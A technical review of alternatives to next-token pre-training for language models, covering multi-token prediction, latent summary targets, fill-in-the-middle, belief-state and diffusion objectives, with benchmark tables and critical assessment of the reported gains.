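Multi-token prediction can speed up text generation, which gives developers a reason to adopt it even if it teaches a model nothing. A transformer normally needs one pass through all its layers for each token it writes, but a single pass can check many tokens in parallel. In speculative decoding, the extra heads draft a few tokens, and the next pass computes what the model would have written at each position. If the draft after "for" is "all the fish" and the model's own choices are "all", "the" and "food", the model keeps the first two tokens and replaces the third. The finished text is the same as if the model had written it one token at a time.

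Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token model accepted an average of 2.5 of its 3 drafted tokens on code and ran 3.0 times as fast, or 2.7 times as fast on ordinary text. Teoh's 1.2-billion-parameter models accepted about 1.6 to 1.7 of 3 and ran about 1.7 times as fast. Soft-MTP added a further 1% to 2% because it trains the drafts to match the predictions that check them. Zuhri and colleagues got better drafts from chained modules than from separate heads, and much worse ones from token-order prediction. Fast generation matters especially for reinforcement learning, where a model must write huge numbers of answers.

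Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the large models that train with multi-token prediction. The planning paper adds Qwen3-Next and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. These lists cover only developers who publish training reports, so they don't show whether closed models also use it.

DeepSeek, one of the method's main adopters, has since dropped it from a major model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes pre-training the model on 45 trillion tokens without the extra modules. DeepSeek then trained a separate drafting network that proposes five tokens at a time, first with the main network frozen and later with the drafter's gradients blocked from reaching it. This kept the faster generation but lost any benefit the extra loss had for the main network. DeepSeek also changed much else in the model, so we can't tell from the switch how much the extra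 loss had helped. Teoh considers it an open question how well a drafter works on a network that was never trained to anticipate later tokens.

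## Can a model learn from predicting a summary of the future instead of its words?

It can, but the benefit varies a lot by task. The usual method is latent prediction, which trains the model to predict an internal vector representing upcoming text. Models trained this way solve planning puzzles that next-token models fail, and they usually lose less next-token accuracy than models that predict several exact tokens. On general benchmarks, the best methods gain two to three points and others gain nothing. Most of these methods predict only a few tokens ahead, so the results are weak evidence about dependencies that span pages.

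### Why predict the gist?

The subject of distant text is often predictable, even though its exact wording mostly isn't. Someone who reads the opening of a report on a murder trial can't guess the fiftieth word after it, but can expect "jury" and "verdict" to appear later. A training target that keeps only the predictable part should avoid much of the noise that Teoh found in multi-token prediction.

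In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared predicting individual future tokens with predicting a summary of them, using 8-billion-parameter models that each had one extra output head beside the next-token head. When the extra head predicted the token two places ahead, the model solved 67.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems within 16 attempts. When it predicted tokens drawn at random from the next 4, 12 or 32, the model solved 63.9%, 62.1% and 59.8%. When it predicted which words would occur anywhere in the next 12 or 100 tokens, regardless of order, the model solved 69.9% and 71.4%.

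### A target the model can make trivial

Most of these methods take the target vector from the same model that training is adjusting, which creates a loophole. Suppose the extra loss is

loss = 1 − cos(predicted vector, actual vector)

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. If the model gives every position in every text the same vector, the prediction is always right and the loss is always 0, but the vectors no longer contain any information. Researchers call this collapse.

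The next-token loss helps prevent the model from producing the same final vector everywhere, because it would then have to predict the same word everywhere. Most methods also add a stop-gradient, which treats the target as fixed so that training improves the prediction instead of moving the target towards it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that the stop-gradient improved results in small tests even with the next-token loss. Other methods take the target from something the model can't change, such as a second network or a plain list of words.

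*LightMTP* also tries penalising similar vectors directly. It scales the vectors in a text to length 1, averages them, and adds the length of the average to the loss. That length is 1 if all the vectors are identical and close to 0 if they point in many directions. The penalty made upcoming tokens easier to read from the vectors, but it raised perplexity on both test texts.

A latent target can be too easy to predict even when the representations don't collapse. *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model's last layer to match a vector from its fourth layer. When the target came from the same position, the extra loss fell to about 0.03, but the model averaged 18.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 21.1 for next-token training. When the target came from the next position, the model averaged 23.6. Matching the current position only requires the last layer to keep information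 the model already has, so a low loss on a latent target doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful.

### Future Summary Prediction

Future Summary Prediction, a method from Mahajan and colleagues, keeps the next-token loss and adds one head that predicts a summary of the text that starts two tokens ahead.

Their simpler summary is a bag of words, which marks every token in the vocabulary with a 1 if it occurs in the coming window and a 0 if it doesn't. After "So long and thanks for", the next token is "all", and the bag for the rest of the phrase marks "the" and "fish" with a 1. The head gives each vocabulary token its own probability p, and the loss is −ln p for a token marked 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a token marked 0. Weighting the loss terms can reduce the influence of common tokens such as "the".

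The learned summary comes from a second language model that reads text from right to left. After reading "fish" and then "the", this reverse model predicts "all", and the internal vector it uses to do so holds what the later text reveals about that word. The main model, which has read only "So long and thanks for", learns to predict this vector, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. The summary should therefore leave out later text that is irrelevant to the next word. But the reverse model also learns by predicting one token at a time, so the dilution argument presumably applies to it too, and its summaries may mostly describe nearby text.

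Networks trained to predict the bag of words solved path-star graphs with two paths of six or eight nodes. Small networks trained to predict only one or two tokens fitted the training graphs perfectly but did poorly on new ones, and adding four extra token heads didn't solve the eight-node version. At the graph's central node, the bag contains every node on the way to the goal, much like Frydenlund's ranking of future nodes but without the order.

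To show where a bag of words fails, Mahajan and colleagues strung together several of the sibling puzzles from Nagarajan and colleagues' work, in which a model writes a set of children followed by their parent. The later puzzles in a text are unrelated to the current one. All the networks eventually learned the task, including those trained only on the next token, so the comparison was about how fast they learned. Predicting the bag of words sped up learning only when a text held no more than about six puzzles, because the bag also includes nodes from the later puzzles. Predicting the learned summary sped up learning at every number of puzzles tested.

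They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the models get 16 attempts at each mathematics or code problem and one at each ARC science question.

| Test | Next token | Two tokens | Two tokens, DeepSeek design | Words in next 12 | Words in next 100 | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
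| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 45.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 |

The learned summary beat next-token training on five of the six tests and by 2.7 points on average, though its gain on MATH is smaller than its standard error. Next-token training did best on GSM8K. For most methods, the published standard error on ARC is zero to three decimal places. Three separately trained models are unlikely to produce that, so each column probably comes from a single training run. Mahajan and colleagues also trained 3-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens. In those models, the learned summary gained only 0.6 points on average, and the DeepSeek design did best on four of the six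 tests.

These comparisons use equal amounts of text but not equal computation. The reverse model is as large as the main one and trains for as many steps, so the method roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Mahajan and colleagues leave the reverse model out of the compute comparison. They argue that developers can spread its computation over later models, and that good text is now scarcer than computing power. They tested the second point by training on 50 billion tokens repeated 20 times, and every method with a future target then beat next-token training. They didn't test whether a next-token model given the same total computation, for example a larger one, could match the learned-summary method.

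An outside test of Future Summary Prediction gave mixed results. *LightMTP* reimplements the method in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models that showed the published gain. The method scored 40.3 on a suite of 22 general tests, against 40.4 for next-token training. After fine-tuning on code, it solved 21.1% of MBPP problems within ten attempts, against 15.2% for next-token training. On the Countdown puzzles, it averaged 34.9% against 46.4%, because accuracy fell late in training in two of its three runs.

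### Predicting the next internal state

NextLat, the method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, avoids the problem of unpredictable wording by including the next token in the predictor's input. The predictor, a small extra network, uses the true next token and the model's final-layer vector at one position to predict the final-layer vector at the next position. It can run again on its own output to predict vectors at later positions. A further loss compares the token probabilities computed from the predicted vector with those computed from the real one.

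Unlike an ordinary transformer, the extra network has no access to the earlier text, so the vector it starts from has to contain everything it needs. The paper proves that if the next-token predictions and the vector predictions are both exact, every vector is a belief state, meaning a summary of the past that is enough to predict everything after it. The vector gives the probabilities of the next token, and the vector and that token together give the next vector. Repeating these two steps gives predictions for the rest of the text. The proof covers only exact predictions, so it doesn't show how good a summary an imperfect model will form.

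In the path-star graph where the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7, the extra network must turn the vector at 4 and the token 8 into a vector that predicts 2. It has no access to the list of edges, so the vector at 4 must already contain the relevant edges. This may be why the shortcut does so little harm. Trained on the original 200,000 fixed graphs, NextLat solved close to 100% of new graphs on all three shapes tested, the largest with seven paths of seven nodes. None of the other methods did so.

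On Countdown, next-token models solved 33.1% of problems. A model trained to predict one extra token solved 39.2%, and NextLat with one step of vector prediction solved 54.8%. With eight steps, the two methods scored almost the same, at 57.3% and 58.7%, so predicting vectors instead of tokens helped most when the horizon was short. Most failed answers went wrong in the last of the three equations, where the model wrote incorrect arithmetic to reach the target.

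Gains on ordinary text were much smaller. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the average score on eight multiple-choice and word-completion tests was 58.82 with next-token training, 58.79 with one-step NextLat and 59.21 with two-step NextLat. The two-step version raised the next-token loss by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.045 for ordinary multi-token prediction over the same distance. One step didn't measurably slow training, but two steps slowed it by about 10% and eight steps by 44%. The paper reports that the vector loss sometimes rose during training and behaved differently with different optimisers, which makes it hard to predict how it would behave at larger scale.

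On a task that requires tracking the result of repeated rearrangements of five items, two-layer transformers trained on sequences of length 12 failed at length 36. The extra network, started from the transformer's first vector and then run alone, stayed above 95% accuracy at length 36, having learned an update rule that the transformer couldn't apply for that long.

When a network repeatedly predicts from its own output, errors build up. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that the error of a single latent prediction can diverge from the error after many. Shi and colleagues designed HiLP, a successor to NextLat from an overlapping team, to reduce this build-up. HiLP combines the last few vectors into one coarser vector and trains a second network to predict that vector a whole window ahead, without seeing the tokens in between. In 1-billion-parameter models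 trained on 100 billion tokens, it predicted more accurately than NextLat at longer distances, up to the eight steps measured. On HumanEval, the models solved 8.77% of problems at the first attempt with next-token training, 9.21% with multi-token prediction, 10.58% with NextLat and 11.33% with HiLP. HiLP's gain over NextLat is about one of HumanEval's 164 problems.

### Targets from the model's middle layers

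Next Implicit Token Prediction, a method from Zhang and colleagues, predicts only one token ahead. It is meant to improve how the model's internal vectors are spread out, rather than to teach long-range dependencies. The next-token loss constrains a vector mainly in the directions that affect the probabilities of likely words, and the researchers measured final vectors pointing in increasingly similar directions as training went on. They therefore train the final vector to predict the vector that an early layer, about a fifth of the way up the model, produces for the next token. That early vector already depends on context, so it can differ between a river bank and a bank that lends money.

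Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text, and the method added about 2% to the computation. The largest model had 9 billion parameters and used about 1 billion of them for each token. The method raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, from 15.3 to 21.0, and its average on 13 benchmarks from 40.3 to 42.9. The two smaller models of this type gained an average of 0.8 and 2.1 points. In a control experiment that penalised similar vectors without predicting anything, performance didn't improve, so the gain depends on having a prediction target.

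*LightMTP* predicts the vectors at a layer two-thirds of the way up the network, and it predicts further ahead, usually four to ten tokens. Unlike NextLat's, its extra head doesn't receive the tokens in between. One version predicts only the vector k places ahead, and the other predicts all k vectors at once. The head adds at most 1% to the number of parameters.

At about 1.5 billion parameters, the single-vector version raised Countdown accuracy from 46.4% to 56.7% with eight-token lookahead. A version of Meta's multi-token method reached 58.9%, but it added 75 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million for the single-vector version. After each equation, the target number remained reachable more often than with next-token training, which suggests that the first steps were better planned. On the 22 general tests, the versions scored between 40.1 and 40.6, with no gain or loss. The token-based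 methods scored between 35.8 and 39.9, although they trained on 12% to 21% more text to make up for their extra parameters.

The improvements in other skills look local. On code, the models made fewer naming, syntax and indentation errors. On school mathematics, they more often gave the answer in the required format, but the increase, from 4.9% to 5.7%, is smaller than the variation between runs.

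### Predicting whole concepts

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes the largest test, an 8.9-billion-parameter model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. Its method, Next Concept Prediction, treats the average internal vector of four consecutive tokens as one "concept". The first 16 layers process tokens, the next 8 predict the next concept from the earlier ones, and the last 16 use the predicted concept to generate the next four tokens. The middle layers work on a sequence a quarter as long, so each needs about a quarter of the computation of an ordinary layer.

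To keep the targets from drifting, the model must build its predictions from a limited set of learned values. It divides each concept into 32 pieces, keeps a table of 128 typical values for each piece, and predicts each piece as a weighted average of those values. A separate loss moves the values towards the actual concepts without changing the layers that produce the concepts.

Unlike the other methods, this one is still used when the model generates text, so it changes the architecture as well as the objective. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, after 51.3% of the tokens, and finished 0.091 nats lower. It averaged 49.04 on the benchmarks, against 46.59 for OLMo-3-7B. After a second stage of training on a different mix of text, its lead shrank to 0.59 points and its code average fell below OLMo's.

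The team used smaller controlled runs to find out where the gain came from. In the first 200 billion tokens, the middle layers lowered the loss even without a concept target, and extra connections between layers and the concept loss each lowered it further. The full model came close to an ordinary 40-layer model while using 85% of its computation. The team also compared 3-billion-parameter models with equal computation, giving the ordinary model the same extra connections. Over 150 billion tokens, the average loss was 2.3805 nats for the ordinary model and 2.3707 for the concept model. This gain of about 0.01 nats is much smaller than the headline gap, partly because the average includes early training, when the concept model had less of an advantage. Adding multi-token prediction lowered the losses to 2.3739 and 2.3664, but required about 15% more computation.

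This table compares the latent methods:

| Method | What it predicts | How far ahead | Extra training cost | Largest model | Main result, against next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextLat | Final vector, given the true next token | 1 to 8 tokens | None at one step, 10% slower at two | 1.3 billion | Average of 59.2 against 58.8 |
| HiLP | The same, plus a blend of recent vectors | One short window | A second predictor and an attention module | 1 billion | HumanEval 11.3% against 8.8% |
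| Next Implicit Token Prediction | Early-layer vector | 1 token | About 2% more computation | 9 billion, 1 billion active | MMLU-Pro 21.0 against 15.3 |
| *LightMTP* | Middle-layer vectors | Up to 10 tokens | At most 1% more parameters | 1.5 billion | Countdown 56.7% against 46.4% |
| Next Concept Prediction | Average vector of four tokens | The next four tokens | About 6% more computation | 8.9 billion | Same loss with 51% of the text |

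### Counting different wordings as right

Training can also reward meaning over wording by accepting several words as correct. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, point out that ordinary training treats "mom" as an error when the text has "mother". They took sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and newspaper abstracts, and used a dictionary or a language model to find synonyms and broader terms for each noun. They either trained on copies of each sentence with the alternatives filled in, or changed the loss to the average of −ln p over all the accepted words.

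The averaged loss penalises a model for being sure of one acceptable word. Suppose "mother" and "mom" are both acceptable. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 has a loss of 1.55, while a model that gives each 0.50 has a loss of 0.69. Summing the probabilities before taking the log would reward any acceptable answer, and the first model's loss would be −ln(0.90 + 0.05), or 0.05. The word lists are also loose, since the paper's example gives "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms for "cake".

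The experiment started from Llama-3-8B, which was already pre-trained, and used about 8,000 training sentences for each version. Iyer and colleagues report lower perplexity and better results than ordinary training on seven classification tests, such as detecting spam and hate speech. But they tried eight concept versions and only two of ordinary further training, which favours the concept side when only the best results are compared. Scores also varied widely, from 33% to 86% on one test. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with all three text sources combined, ordinary training scored 87.2% and the best concept version 85.5%. Iyer and colleagues didn't test pre-training or long-range ability.

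### Longer reach or better models generally?

The strongest gain for almost no extra computation comes from a method that looks only one token ahead. This suggests that latent targets improve a model's general skill more than its reach. LAMBADA is the nearest thing to a shared test of reach. It asks for the last word of a short story, which a reader can guess only from sentences before the final one. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

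| Method | Parameters | Next-token training | With the latent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextLat, two steps | 1.3 billion | 42.1 | 43.9 |
| Future summaries, reimplemented | 1.5 billion | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| *LightMTP*, ten vectors | 1.5 billion | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Next Implicit Token Prediction | 9 billion | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Next Concept Prediction, first stage | 8.9 billion | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The gains are at most about two points, and the passages are far shorter than the documents in RULER or LongBench. NextLat provides some more direct evidence. After training on children's stories, its vectors predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead better than those of any rival method, even when it was trained to predict only one step ahead, but 20 tokens is only a sentence or two. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* leaves long-context training to future work, though it expects concepts to help there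 because they shorten the sequence.

*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026), which trains on a related bag-of-tokens target, attributes substantial gains in sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each token of text, to summary and concept targets. The gain per unit of computation is less certain, because Future Summary Prediction doubles the computation, and NextLat's one-step version, which adds almost none, doesn't improve the benchmark average.

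Independent confirmation of NextLat's results is scarce. Shi and colleagues also found it ahead of next-token training, but the two teams overlap. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses NextLat's loss as one part of a larger design, which shows that others find it usable but does not replicate the results. The reimplemented baselines are another reason for caution. DeepSeek's multi-token design scored about ten points below next-token training on ARC in the 8-billion-parameter comparison, and in the *LightMTP* tests it solved 0.2% of MBPP problems before fine-tuning, against 5.0% for next-token training. Yet it was the strongest method at 3 billion parameters, and developers have used it in very large models. Differences of a few points between objectives may therefore depend as much on how a team implements and tunes each one as on the objective itself.

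## Does it help to learn text in an order other than left to right?

Learning text in another order helps a great deal on small puzzles where the easiest part to work out doesn't come first, but there is little sign so far that it helps on ordinary language. The chain rule holds for any order of tokens, so a model could correctly predict a text from its last token to its first, or from the middle outward. But the order affects how hard each prediction is, and therefore what gradient descent finds, as the reversed answers on path-star graphs showed. The best order varies from one text to the next, so researchers have tried copying later text to an earlier place, training on a text from both ends, and training a model to fill gaps anywhere.

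### Copying later text to an earlier place

The least disruptive approach keeps an ordinary left-to-right model and changes its training text. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copy a piece of later text to an earlier point, put it between two special markers, and leave the original where it was. They call the method TRELAWNEY, after the seer in the Harry Potter books. For the path-star graph whose answer is 4, 8, 2, 7, the training text becomes

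4 ( 2 ) 8 2 7

with parentheses standing for the markers. Predicting the copied 2 takes one lookup from the goal, and predicting the 8 takes one more, so the model no longer has to make both lookups before it writes anything. The copied piece works like the hidden symbols that Lin and colleagues analysed, which a model writes before the visible text.

Half the training examples stay in their ordinary form so that the model can still write without markers. The loss leaves out the opening marker because its position is arbitrary, but includes the closing one so that the model learns where a copied piece should end.

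Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on path-star graphs. A separate set of models learned to find groups of nodes that can all reach one another, by writing out each step of a standard algorithm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the copied piece came from a random later place:

| Task | Ordinary training | With copies, writing normally | With copies, writing a later piece first |
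|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 paths of 10 nodes | 50 | 50 | 91 |
| Node groups, size 11 | 62 | 72 | 78 |
| Node groups, size 15 | 27 | 48 | 51 |

After training, the model no longer needed the markers on five-node paths. This fits Frydenlund's explanation, since the copies supply the easier problems that the original task lacks. On ten-node paths, the model had to write some of the later nodes first. Model size also mattered. Llama 3.2 3B solved the ten-node paths without markers. With only ordinary next-token training, it scored 100% on problems with two or five paths of five nodes, where the older GPT-2 Large had performed at chance, but it still failed with 20 paths.

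Results on stories were mixed. In these experiments, the copied text specified which sentence the model should write and how many sentences ahead to place it. When users supplied such a goal, GPT-4 preferred the results 76.5% of the time to those of an ordinary model given its goals through example prompts. When nobody supplied a goal, GPT-4 preferred the TRELAWNEY model's stories only 40.4% of the time, with a confidence interval of 36% to 45%. Thankaraj and colleagues say that the judge mostly objected to the endings and that coherence didn't suffer, but the interval excludes an even split. The method made the model easier to steer but didn't improve its storytelling. All these experiments fine-tuned models that already had ordinary pre-training, so the study didn't test pre-training with this method.

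### Reading from both ends

Fill-in-the-middle, a method from 2022, also rearranges the training text. It cuts out a span, moves it to the end, and trains on the result with ordinary next-token prediction. "So long and thanks for all the fish" might become "So long", then "the fish", then "and thanks for all". The model learns to write text that fits what comes before and after it, which is useful for completing code in the middle of a file.

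Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found in *The Belief State Transformer* that fill-in-the-middle did poorly on path-star graphs. They suspect the network could still find shortcuts too easily. The experimental settings may also have contributed, since naming an intermediate node as the goal also failed in their tests but worked in Frydenlund's.

Their own design uses two networks during training. A forward encoder reads from the start of the text, and a backward encoder reads from the end. For any beginning and any ending with a gap between them, the model predicts the first missing token and the last missing token:

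loss = −ln P(first token of the gap | beginning, ending) − ln P(last token of the gap | beginning, ending)

If the beginning is "So long and" and the ending is "the fish", the targets are "thanks" and "all". The method trains on every such pair of beginning and ending. A 256-token story has about 33,000 of these pairs, compared with 256 next-token predictions.

This changes what the network has to learn on the graph where the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. When the beginning stops at 4, the last missing token is 7 if the ending is empty, 2 if the ending is "7", and 8 if the ending is "2, 7". Each prediction takes at most one lookup, and together they trace the path backward. The backward encoder receives only the end of the path, so the forward encoder's vector at 4 has to supply the information about the edges.

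After training, the method drops the backward encoder and feeds the model a fixed vector for "no ending", so generation runs from left to right as usual. The model solved all three graph shapes tested, which had two paths of 5 nodes, five paths of 5 nodes, and two paths of 20 nodes. Next-token training stayed at chance on each, and teacherless training solved only the smallest. Removing either the backward encoder or the prediction of the last missing token reduced accuracy to chance.

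Hu, Ahn and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, the forward vector is a belief state, the kind of complete summary that NextLat is also designed to learn. They prove this by generating the rest of the text backward from that vector, one token at a time. They also construct cases in which a perfect next-token or multi-token predictor doesn't form a belief state. This matters less for an ordinary transformer, because it can use all its earlier vectors and doesn't need any one of them to contain everything.

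Training on so many pairs takes a lot of computation. On children's stories, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary model, and its next-token loss was worse, at 1.013 nats against 0.929. A revised version uses 2% of the pairs, uses one network for both directions and gives most of the weight to ordinary next-token prediction. It trained about four times more slowly than the ordinary model and matched its loss, at 0.926. The path-star results come from the original version, so it isn't clear whether the revised version would reproduce them.

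GPT-4 rated the Belief State Transformer's stories better than a fill-in-the-middle model's 64% of the time when the task was to connect a given beginning to a given ending. The study didn't compare the Belief State Transformer's stories with an ordinary next-token model's.

### Learning to fill any gap

Diffusion language models go further and give up a fixed order altogether. Training hides a random set of tokens and has the model restore them from the ones that remain:

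loss = average over random choices of hidden positions of the sum, over hidden positions n, of −ln P(xₙ | visible tokens)

In practice, the terms also have weights that depend on how much of the text is hidden. Next-token prediction is the special case in which the visible tokens are always the ones to the left. For a sequence of four tokens, next-token training predicts each token from one context, which makes four predictions. Masked training can predict each token from any of the 2³ = 8 subsets of the other three, which makes 32.

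A row of a 4 × 4 Sudoku, which uses the digits 1 to 4, shows why this can help. Suppose the top row is empty and its answer is 1, 2, 3, 4. The clues in each cell's column and 2 × 2 box leave these options:

| Cells filled so far | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Cell 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 | **4** |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 | **3** | **4** |
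| Cells 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | **2** | **3** | **4** |

A diffusion model starts with all four cells hidden, fills the one whose digit it predicts with the highest probability, and runs again with that cell visible. Here it fills the row from right to left, and every step needs only simple elimination. A left-to-right model must start with cell 1, where simple elimination leaves three options. If it picks at random among the options at each cell, it gets the row right with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 8%. It can do better only by working through the other cells internally before it writes the first digit.

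The diffusion model gets the same 8% if it fills all four cells in one pass, because it can't use any of its guesses to inform the others. So a flexible order helps only if the model uses several passes.

Masked training also gives the model the same problem at every level of difficulty. It sometimes hides only cell 1, which is then trivial to predict, sometimes cells 1 and 2, and sometimes the whole row. Next-token training gives the model only the hardest version of cell 1, and then reveals the answer.

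### Comparisons on puzzles

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Autoregression* with a small graph puzzle. Each graph had one correct path and one distracting branch, and they varied how many steps ahead the model had to look to avoid the branch. They made the puzzle symmetrical, so that reversing the answer would only move the difficulty elsewhere. With 50,000 examples and the same small transformer, next-token models solved the puzzles that needed a lookahead of 0 or 1 steps and did barely better than guessing on the rest. Models trained on reversed answers solved only the puzzles at the opposite end of the range, while a diffusion model solved puzzles at every distance.

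Increasing the next-token model from 6 million to 1.5 billion parameters didn't enable it to solve the puzzle at the longer distances, but LLaMA 7B, which already had ordinary pre-training on text, could solve it after fine-tuning. A next-token model can therefore learn the puzzle, but it needs far more data or a much better starting point.

On the Countdown arithmetic puzzles, the gap grew with the number of values to combine. The table shows the percentage solved:

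| Model | Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, from scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| Next-token, pre-trained LLaMA | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion, from scratch | 6 million | 98.1 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| Diffusion, from scratch | 85 million | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |

None of the auxiliary objectives in the previous two sections raised accuracy on Countdown above 65%, though the set-ups differ. As in the NextLat tests, most of the next-token model's arithmetic errors came in the last equation. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The arithmetic was wrong in 48.9% of its final equations, compared with 0.2% of its first ones.

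The diffusion model in the table also gives extra weight to the tokens it finds hard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Ye, Gao and colleagues tested these factors separately on the four-number puzzles. Without the extra weighting, and filling positions in random order, the model still solved 82.1%. Filling the easiest positions first raised this to 87.3%, and weighting the loss raised it to 91.5%. When the model had to write the whole answer in a single pass, it solved 75%. So on this puzzle, most of the advantage comes from what the network learns in masked training, not from the order in which it writes the answer. On five-number puzzles, the single-pass version solved 12.7%, against 46.6% with more passes, so order matters more as the puzzles get harder.

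On 9 × 9 Sudoku, the diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved all 1,000 test puzzles after training on 100,000 games. The next-token models, which wrote the grid row by row, solved 20.7%, and a fine-tuned LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%.

### How much of the advantage is the order?

Filling in a Sudoku row by row puts a next-token model at a disadvantage, but next-token prediction doesn't require that order. The Sudoku tests in *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) include a fairer comparison, a next-token model by Shah and colleagues that learns which cell to fill next. Neither Ye, Gao and colleagues nor the other Sudoku comparison below includes such a model, so their figures probably overstate how much difference the training objective itself makes.

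The clearest test of this point uses path-star graphs. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained left-to-right and diffusion models with the same 12-layer transformer on up to 50 million different graphs. Both kinds learned the task almost perfectly on most graph shapes, but the left-to-right models needed many more examples as the graphs grew. The researchers recorded which token the diffusion models filled at each step and found that these models started at the goal and worked back to the centre, one lookup at a time.

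Trainin and colleagues then changed the task to remove this advantage. When the answer ran from the goal to the centre, left-to-right models needed about as many examples as diffusion models. When the answer was only the first step, so that a diffusion model couldn't fill in the rest of the path beforehand, it needed as many examples as a left-to-right model. They conclude that the diffusion models hadn't learned to look ahead and had instead found an efficient way to avoid doing so.

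They also report that left-to-right models learned the original task when the loss covered the list of edges as well as the path, as in ordinary pre-training, but failed with the same number of training graphs when it covered only the path. They don't know why the edge list helps. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Frydenlund's networks failed with 100 million examples.

A flexible order is still useful when nobody knows the right order in advance. In one variant, Trainin and colleagues named a node in the middle of the path and put a junction at both ends, so a model would meet a junction whether it wrote the path forward or in reverse. The diffusion model learned to start from the middle node and work outward in both directions.

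The method works poorly when the model fills too many positions at once. On two paths of 20 nodes, average accuracy per position was 99.96% when the model filled one token per pass, 99.6% with two, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. The model had learned single lookups well but could not reliably chain four or eight of them in one pass.

The diffusion model's lead seems to be much smaller among full-sized models than among the small networks in the table above. *LaDiR* (2025), which presents its own method for reasoning with diffusion, compares two general models with 8 billion parameters, LLaMA and the diffusion model LLaDA, after fine-tuning them on four-number Countdown. It reports that its method beat LLaMA by more than 25% and LLaDA by more than 20%, which suggests that LLaDA was only slightly ahead of LLaMA.

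Trainin and colleagues also gave puzzles to already trained models without fine-tuning them. Google's DiffusionGemma did best on Countdown and on 100 Sudokus. It beat Gemma 4, the left-to-right model Google made it from, even though Gemma 4 could write out its reasoning first. DiffusionGemma did substantially worse than the other models on trip planning, which requires a day-by-day itinerary that fits the available flights. Trainin and colleagues blame this largely on answers in a format their scoring program couldn't read.

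### Coarse structure first

The puzzles reward an order based on certainty. Another possibility is to settle the broad content of a text first and the wording later. Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Concept Modeling*, do this at Stanford with two networks. (Next Concept Prediction, from the previous section, has a similar name but still writes its tokens from left to right.)

Their first network learns to encode a text in levels. The top level has a few codes for the whole text, each level below has more, and the last has one code per token. Each level records only what the levels above left out, much as 7.3 can be recorded as 7 plus a correction of 0.3. During training, the network often has to rebuild the text from just the top few levels, which pushes the most important information into them.

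The second network, a transformer, predicts all the codes in a level at once, adds them to what it has so far, and moves down to the next level. The first network then turns the finished codes into words. In a translation from German, for example, the early levels give a rough version of the sentence and later levels correct and complete it.

On Sudoku, Next-Concept Modeling beat both the next-token and the diffusion models. The table gives the percentage of grids solved, by the number of clues, for models with 25 to 29 million parameters:

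| Model | Passes per puzzle | 40 clues | 35 clues | 30 clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 128 | 14.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| MDLM, a standard masked diffusion model | 128 | 92.0 | 77.1 | 30.2 |
| FMLM+, the best diffusion model tested | 16 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 81.3 |
| Next-Concept Modeling | 12 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 86.1 |

Kumbong and colleagues suggest that fixing the overall structure before the details helps with global planning. The Sudoku scores are consistent with this, but the effect can't be isolated because the model's codes, network and training all differ from those of its rivals. Scores also vary widely among diffusion models, so hiding tokens and restoring them is not enough by itself to solve the hardest grids.

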